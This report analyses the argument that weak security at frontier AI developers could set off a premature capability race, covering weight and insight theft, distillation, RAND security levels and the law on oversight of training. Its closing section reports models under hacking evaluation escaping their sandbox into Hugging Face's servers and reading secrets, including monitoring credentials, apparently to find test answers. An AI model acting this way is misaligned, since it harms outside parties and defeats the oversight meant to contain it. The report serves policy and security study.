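# Weak security in frontier AI development and the risk of a premature capability race

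## The argument that weak security brings on a race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. A small number of companies build them, most in the United States and China. According to one well-known argument, weak security could lead to a dangerous race. If developers protect their models, methods and computers poorly, and nobody outside checks how developers use these, then theft, secret training and reckless haste all become easier. Competitors who see this, or merely fear it, speed up, and someone reaches a dangerous capability before anyone knows how to make it safe.

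People who accept the argument support very different policies. Some want governments to guard the leading laboratories as they guard weapons plants, so that one country can keep its lead and use the time carefully. Others want every country to stop developing frontier AI. A sceptic can reply that the companies would race just as hard even if their security were perfect.

### What there is to steal

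Developers begin with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. For weeks or months, they run text, code and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, and after each batch the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the network's predictions. They then train it further on problems with checkable answers and on examples of good and bad behaviour. The final numbers are called the model weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

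The chips and data centres are the bulkiest asset and the hardest to steal. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio estimates that tens of thousands of GPUs, the main type of chip used to train AI, would be needed. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen Nvidia H100s at about $500,000, so 20,000 of them would cost about $625 million. Training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the usual measure of a project's scale. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

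Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built much of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* on the fact that a model's weights are only a file, so an adversary who copies them gets the product of all the money and talent that went into them. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

Another asset is algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make training more effective. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American policy research organisation RAND, locates them in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and warns that some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights, but still possible to protect. Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing them would help China as much as a tenfold or larger increase in computing power. Because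 staff carry these insights in their heads, they are both an asset and a weak point. He estimated that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, while only dozens at any one laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough.

A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without touching any of this. In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reported that American security agencies accused China-based companies of doing this systematically. The warning concerned six firms and the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation,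 because the copying goes through the same interface that customers use.

### Vacuums, races and rogue actors

A security vacuum exists when nobody protects valuable AI assets or activities well and nobody effectively oversees them. Protection keeps thieves out, while oversight means that somebody other than the developer knows what the developer is doing and can object. The distinction is useful because a laboratory could be well protected against theft and still train AI recklessly.

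A capability race is competition in which each developer's speed depends on how fast it believes its rivals are moving, whether or not that belief is true. A company that hurries only to please its customers is not in a race, because it would hurry just as much if its rivals stood still.

Development is premature when it reaches a capability before the means to make it safe exist. This depends on whether safety work keeps pace with capabilities, so fast progress need not be premature and slow progress can be. OpenAI had this in mind when it wrote in its Charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this passage to argue for joint safety research.

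A rogue actor is a state, company, group or insider that obtains or builds dangerous AI outside the rules others accept. These four kinds of actor are quite different.

A state has the most options. It can hack, bribe or recruit, and it can also build its own data centres and practise covert scaling, which means training at large scale while hiding it from rivals, regulators or treaty partners. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents in hacking, for reconnaissance and data exfiltration.

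A criminal or terrorist group could not afford to train a frontier model and would have to steal one. It could then do harm with the stolen weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, raises the concern that thieves would escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. No laboratory expects a ransomware gang to beat it to the next generation of models, so the danger of a race comes from the gang selling or leaking the weights, which would let every developer with enough chips build on them.

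Insiders already have access to a developer's secrets and may take them or sell them. Aschenbrenner points to the arrest of a Chinese national over the theft of AI code from Google. Insiders could also do harm without stealing anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) raises the possibility that employees could use an unreleased model for large-scale cyberattacks or bioweapons development.

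The last case is a company that scales recklessly and openly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both that company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed about the danger but wrote that he thought the company was trying its best. Whether such a company counts as rogue depends on the rules it is held to, and those are weak. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Better security would do nothing to restrain a company like this, and only oversight could.

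### The five links

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Protection and oversight of frontier AI are weak.
2. Because of this, someone can steal the technology, train in secret or rush.
3. Rivals see this happening, or suspect it.
4. The rivals cut safety work to keep up.
5. A dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards for it.

If each of the argument's five steps had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five together would have about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). These figures are only an illustration, and some routes to a race don't involve theft, such as a company rushing in public. Still, the outcome isn't necessarily likely just because each step is plausible.

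In link 1, "weak" has to mean weak against the attackers who will actually come. For this reason, RAND grades protection on a five-step scale by the attackers it can stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise to hold off cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Aschenbrenner, though alarmed, allowed that defences need only stay ahead of adversaries' current efforts, and he thought in 2024 that China had not yet begun its most extreme efforts.

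Link 2 holds only if the thief can use what he steals. Aschenbrenner conceded that the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would not help China much without the recipe behind them. He feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research itself. In passages of its safety framework reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind likewise recommends exceptional security for models that could automate AI research, because anyone with unrestricted access and enough computing power might soon reach much more powerful systems. Bengio explains that a developer pays for training once and can then run many copies side by side, so a model as good as a laboratory's best few researchers would multiply its research workforce by orders of magnitude. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still need a great many chips to run the copies,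 so the likely thieves are states and large companies.

Link 2 is also a causal claim. A security expert whom Aschenbrenner cites estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private security effort, if it made the theft its first priority. If so, corporate carelessness explains less than it seems to, and only government-scale protection would prevent the theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but this settles little, because a theft by quiet copying would not appear in the public record.

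Link 3 depends on the victim discovering or suspecting the theft, because an undiscovered theft speeds up the thief without alarming the victim. Discovery is uncertain because thieves keep quiet, but suspicion arises more easily. Scher and colleagues expect every party to an AI treaty to want proof that the others have no secret projects. The dispute over distillation shows that rivals do notice copying. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic complained that Chinese competitors were closing the gap by unauthorised distillation, and asked for tighter export controls. The argument leaves out this kind of response, in which a developer tries to slow its rival down rather than cut its own safety work.

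Link 4 holds only if safety work takes time and developers fear coming second more than they fear an accident. It also depends on the front-runner's lead over the next developer, measured in capability or in months. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some of the people who test models for dangerous abilities say they now have far less time to do so before release. But the pressure Axios describes comes from American companies racing one another to market and from the rising cost of computing, not from a theft. This supports the idea that competition reduces the time for safety work, but weakens the idea that poor security sets off that pressure.

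Link 5 depends on how much time safety work needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up. If he is right, losing a lead of that size to a thief would be a disaster. Scher and colleagues think the work could take decades, in which case a lead of some months would not be enough anyway and losing it changes little. If safety turns out to be easy, nobody needs the lead. The argument from theft is therefore strongest over a middle range of difficulty, a condition its supporters seldom state.

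### Where the argument comes from

The part of the argument about racing came first. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, a team can gain speed by skimping on safety, but theft is not included.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner described a worst case in which China steals a model that can automate AI research just before such models begin to improve themselves. The United States would lose its lead, and both countries would go through the most dangerous period with no margin for error. He called for drastically tighter security with government help, including data centres with no connection to outside networks, vetted staff and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He also expected crucial breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, but outsiders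 have no good way to check whether he was right.

Two kinds of proposal followed in 2025. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) takes a national-security approach. It rates the laboratories' defences as far below what they would need against a serious attack by a hostile state, and it treats foreign parts in the supply chain as a further opening for sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, instead favours an internationally coordinated halt. Its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that theft would worsen racing by letting more actors compete at the frontier, a slightly different mechanism from Aschenbrenner's shrinking lead. Six months later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for such a halt, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

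The argument now has many supporters. Harjas (2026) gives the newest full version in a forum post, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, which concludes that American laboratories should not push the frontier until they can withstand a state's hackers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the most important priority. Some of the authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security services. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the related argument that developers must slow down, but authoritarian states must not get ahead.

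Critics dispute different parts of this argument. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) accepts that the United States is in a contest with China but rejects the slowdown. Aschenbrenner answers other, unnamed critics who object that strict security would slow American laboratories too much, or that the United States would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked. MIRI also fears theft, but it doubts that a country that kept its lead would use it safely, and it considers an American national project unacceptably dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) calls the case for an American lead incomplete because nobody has shown how a better model would lead to military domination. He also warns that a large lead could push Beijing to act against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the lead becomes permanent.

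## How well frontier models are protected from theft

The five-step scale for grading a laboratory's protection comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They divided attackers into five classes and described a security level (SL) to match each.

### Five classes of attacker

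| Level | Whom it should stop | People and time behind one attack | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (an insider has less money but more access) | $1 million |
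| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

By RAND's rough figures, a state's top-priority operation may cost a thousand times as much as the most expensive attack that SL3 should stop. RAND says an SL3 system will "likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the same about most top-priority state operations.

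The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights, in nine categories. Four categories concern software and logins: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, access to networks and signals, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company. RAND assigned the defence against each vector to the lowest security level whose corresponding class of attacker scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

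Strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, good software security doesn't stop a bribed engineer. For this reason, each level includes everything below it, and RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The feasibility scores describe a single operation, but a state can try more than once. If it makes 20 independent attempts on one company, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year across all their targets.

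Large models are harder to steal because their weights take longer to copy. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. If the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the servers, copying the file takes about 23 days, which gives the security team that long to notice. RAND includes such limits at SL4, though its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

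The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Experts could therefore dispute a company's claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 even if they knew exactly which measures it had in place.

### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

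A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and off employees' laptops, as RAND expects even at SL2, but it can't confine algorithmic insights this way because researchers need them to do their jobs. In its July 2026 report, RAND applied the same method to insights, with help from 20 experts, and found 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, and five of those concern what people say, see or remember, such as the risk from former employees.

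Valuable insights are often small. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Several attack methods were feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

To protect research insights, RAND proposes compartmentalisation, so that each person sees only the part of the work they need. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) are designed against the same five classes of attacker and supplement the protection of the weights. At ISL2, teams informally keep sensitive research to themselves. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward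 for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

A company may protect its weights and its insights at different levels. RAND gives the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. Such a company would stop most state attempts to steal its current model, but a state could still learn how to build the next one.

### What SL5 would take

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of a standard, written with advice from security staff at frontier laboratories. Its web edition, updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families: access control, configuration management, identification,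 physical protection, programme management, personnel, acquisition of systems, supply-chain risk, protection of communications, and system integrity.

The draft supplements the US government's general catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare. A laboratory following it would do its protected research on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, systems that work directly with the weights would sit in "weight enclaves" and run only tested, digitally signed code. Each enclave would occupy a single facility, and the laboratory would use encrypted drives to move large amounts of data between enclaves.

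Preparation takes a long time partly because of the buildings. The protected areas need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings and shielding against stray signals, and they usually can't have windows. A company can't make all these changes to an ordinary data centre at short notice.

Secure chips also take years to develop. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer or gets hold of the hardware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. A laboratory that wants better chips has to approach the makers during the design stage.

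The workforce may be the hardest part. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels could enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. A company would need time to vet enough people. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough to protect against a state, or whether the government would have to help.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the American government start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. It would then work with industry to build full-scale secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that developing these security tools does not in itself slow AI progress.

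Strict security would make model weights harder to use. Programmers could not work interactively inside a weight enclave, because every piece of code there must first be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because the data would have to be moved between them on drives. RAND expects protecting insights to constrain work noticeably from ISL3 upward. ISL4 imposes strict rules on foreign travel and requires staff to report relationships, and ISL5 ends remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site.

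How much this would slow research is uncertain. In 2024 RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of what the SL4 and SL5 measures would cost. By 2026 the dispute had narrowed a little. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense.

Part of the cost of protecting models from theft may fall as AI improves. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own research, where a model is worth more for internal work than for serving customers. Such a laboratory could take its best model offline without giving up most of the model's value, but a company that depends on selling access to its best model could not.

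### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies, agreed that neither is fully at SL3.

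Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. The objection has some merit, since an outsider may not know about defences that a company keeps secret. But Anthropic had conceded similar weaknesses in a risk report in August. As Faisal recounts, the company treated sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack techniques as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and it added that neither it nor any other frontier developer had good enough security for its strongest models. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating. Excluding sophisticated insiders also matters for the rating because RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including senior researchers.

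Public commitments have been modest as well. In 2025 Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Nevo attributes this to economic incentives, since a company pays for its own security but suffers only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and it falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily and they don't. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and the government should require it.

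*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies are recruiting from the intelligence agencies. RAND wants a security team at SL4 to have this experience, though hiring people is much quicker than rebuilding data centres.

Attackers are also improving. A commentary on Anthropic's August document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes more of the document's changes, including those to the appendix on weight security, to AI's growing hacking ability than to any other cause. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a company that doesn't improve its defences will fall to a lower level as attackers get better tools.

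### What thieves and copiers have taken

One leading model, and perhaps a second, had permanently leaked by early 2024. RAND cited press reports of leaks involving a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts since then, at least through the end of 2025, is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

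In the best-known espionage case, federal prosecutors accused a former Google engineer in a 2024 indictment of taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The case fits RAND's view that people are the main weak point in protecting insights.

In another case, outsiders used models without permission but did not get the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable, and for about two weeks they could use it without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about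 it, but it learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks. If low-level misuse by contractors can go unnoticed for that long, the lack of known thefts by professional spies is even weaker evidence that none have happened.

Distillation has left the most evidence. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

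The American agencies' September advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. MeriTalk reports that it put the total at billions of tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) since late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". The agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

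These findings come from the companies that lost out and from their government, not from a court. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind and said that Beijing takes intellectual property protection seriously. The account numbers and the list of targets make it hard to believe that nothing happened. They are much weaker evidence that copying is the core of Chinese AI development, since the accused companies also do original research. RAND credits DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, and it counts distillation as one of them.

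### What a thief gains

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights also needs computing power and the model's architecture to run it, though he may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, would cost less than $5,000.

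Today's models may well cost more to run, but a rich criminal group could still afford to run one copy. The sixteen H100 chips that Scher and colleagues priced at about $500,000 have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each. Sixteen chips would be far too few to run the many copies needed for AI research, let alone to train a successor.

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, because its developer publishes the weights. Chinese companies have done this with models close to the frontier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who think that this is closing the gap between China and the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1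 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

So a thief who steals a model already on sale gains a few months over someone who waits for the next free release. If the agencies are right about distillation, some free models are only a few months behind because their developers copied from closed ones, and better defences against copying would make the closed models' weights more worth stealing. Either way, an unreleased model is worth more to a thief, because it may be well ahead of anything on sale.

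Stolen insights stay useful for longer than stolen weights because, as RAND explains, a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while weights give him only one model. RAND estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective computing power roughly threefold per year. At that rate, the tenfold gain that Aschenbrenner expected China to get from stolen insights equals about two years of progress. A thief whose methods were only three months behind would gain about 1.3-fold. Benchmark scores can't show which figure is more accurate, because a rival may make up for worse methods with more chips or with copied answers.

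Insights are of little use without hardware, though. Analysts cited by RAND put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, which made frontier AI look cheap, covered computing for the final training run but not earlier research and experiments.

For a criminal or terrorist group, theft matters most when a closed model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can yet do. The advantage lasts only until the free models catch up, but a few months may be enough for a serious attack. A rogue insider usually can't use what he steals on a large scale, and is more dangerous if he supplies it to someone who can. A company already at the frontier has less to gain from a rival's weights, though the rival's methods could still help it.

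Theft matters most when the thief is a state, or a large state-backed company, that has plenty of chips but worse models and methods. It could use a stolen model for AI research and stolen insights to train its next model. Leading companies are also least prepared for this kind of thief, because a state can mount the SL4 and SL5 operations that an SL3 laboratory is not built to stop.

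## Who oversees training inside AI companies

Neither Europe nor the United States requires a company to get permission for a training run, and most of the duties lawmakers have written begin when the company offers the model to customers. By then, its own staff may have used the model for months.

The table shows the situation in December 2026 for a large American developer that also sells in Europe. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

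| Stage | Whom the company must tell | Who may inspect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | European Commission, for very large runs meant for the EU market | Nobody | The company |
| Training | Nobody, unless a reportable incident occurs | Perhaps the AI Office (lawyers disagree) | The company |
| Internal use | California, through regular risk summaries | Perhaps the AI Office (lawyers disagree) | The company, and in part the US Commerce Department |
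| Release | European Commission, California and the public | AI Office, and US agencies if the company volunteers | European Commission within the EU, and the US Commerce Department |

### Before and during training

According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, a company that plans to sell a model in the EU should estimate total training compute before it starts a large run, and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Above this threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission therefore learns about large runs in advance but can't forbid them.

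Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to European Commission guidance. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that the office can demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, and that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The unit in charge had 36 people. The Commission can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

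It is unclear whether any of this applies to a model that the company never sells. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Apollo Research, a company that tests models, argues that the Act still covers most internal use. Frontier companies build their internal models into working systems with tools and permissions, and Apollo considers a model "placed on the market" once that happens. The main exception Apollo accepts is for models that a company trains and uses solely for scientific research.

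The Act's preamble also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Apollo's reading is therefore fairly convincing for an internal assistant that engineers use to build products for customers. It is less convincing for experimental models used only to help develop their successors, and these models matter most for a capability race.

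American states have gone a little further on internal use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Huxiu notes that later retraining counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by training in instalments. These larger developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries, which the public can't see, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

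The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days. Theft of the weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer count without any injury. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model in full without triggering a report under this law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU's 3 percent fine would come to $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million.

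New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but it was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. An Illinois law explicitly lists development among the activities it covers. Even so, Huxiu concludes that the main disclosure duties in the state laws begin at deployment, and that the laws cover training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits.

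### Thirty days before release

The United States has no federal statute on frontier training. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

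The 30-day period was a compromise. A draft in May would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A developer can ask about a model that is still under development, so the order can apply during training, but only if the developer chooses to ask. The order also defines covered models by their hacking skill alone, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking.

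The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have created one, because it invoked no statute that would allow it. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department stopped a release by other means, ordering Anthropic to shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards.

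Because the June letter covered employees, it restricted internal use as well as sales. But the restriction was based on nationality, so American staff could have kept using the models to build successor models. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and they address the risk of theft much better than the risk of reckless training.

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, at first only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government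 approves releases. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

### Models that stay inside

Rules that begin at release miss the models that matter most to the argument about a race. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), every major model spends months inside its company before release. The strongest model at any moment is therefore probably an unreleased one. The essay gives the example of OpenAI, which released GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

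Internal models also speed up the development of their successors, which may help even more. A company with a model that is very good at AI research has a reason not to sell access to it, since competitors would get the same help. The company's lead could then grow for months without a product launch that would bring in regulators.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition developed at a workshop with 20 participants. AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering once losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Developers cross a later threshold when agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the training compute of a current frontier model and the help of only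 a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues consider this second threshold speculative and allow that developers may never cross it.

They want developers to tell their home governments quickly about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used internally. When they wrote, the American and British government testing institutes tested AI models only before external release and had no way to track internal models. California's written summaries and the voluntary arrangement under the June order have since filled part of that gap.

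Secrecy about internal models also affects rivals, who can test a released model quickly but have to guess how capable an unreleased one is. A cautious rival will guess high. Confidential reports to an American agency could restrain a reckless developer, but they would not correct its rivals' guesses or ease their worries, because neither the Chinese government nor competing companies could read the reports.

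### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had directed them to do this, and they were apparently looking for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that was similar in scale to its best public model at the time.

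Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an earlier alert.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face intrusion. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it admits that in late May an internal team noticed models getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected system and the tests resumed, because the leaders handling the outage did not know what the first team had seen. Hugging Face disclosed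 the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came three days later, and the company linked the two events on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

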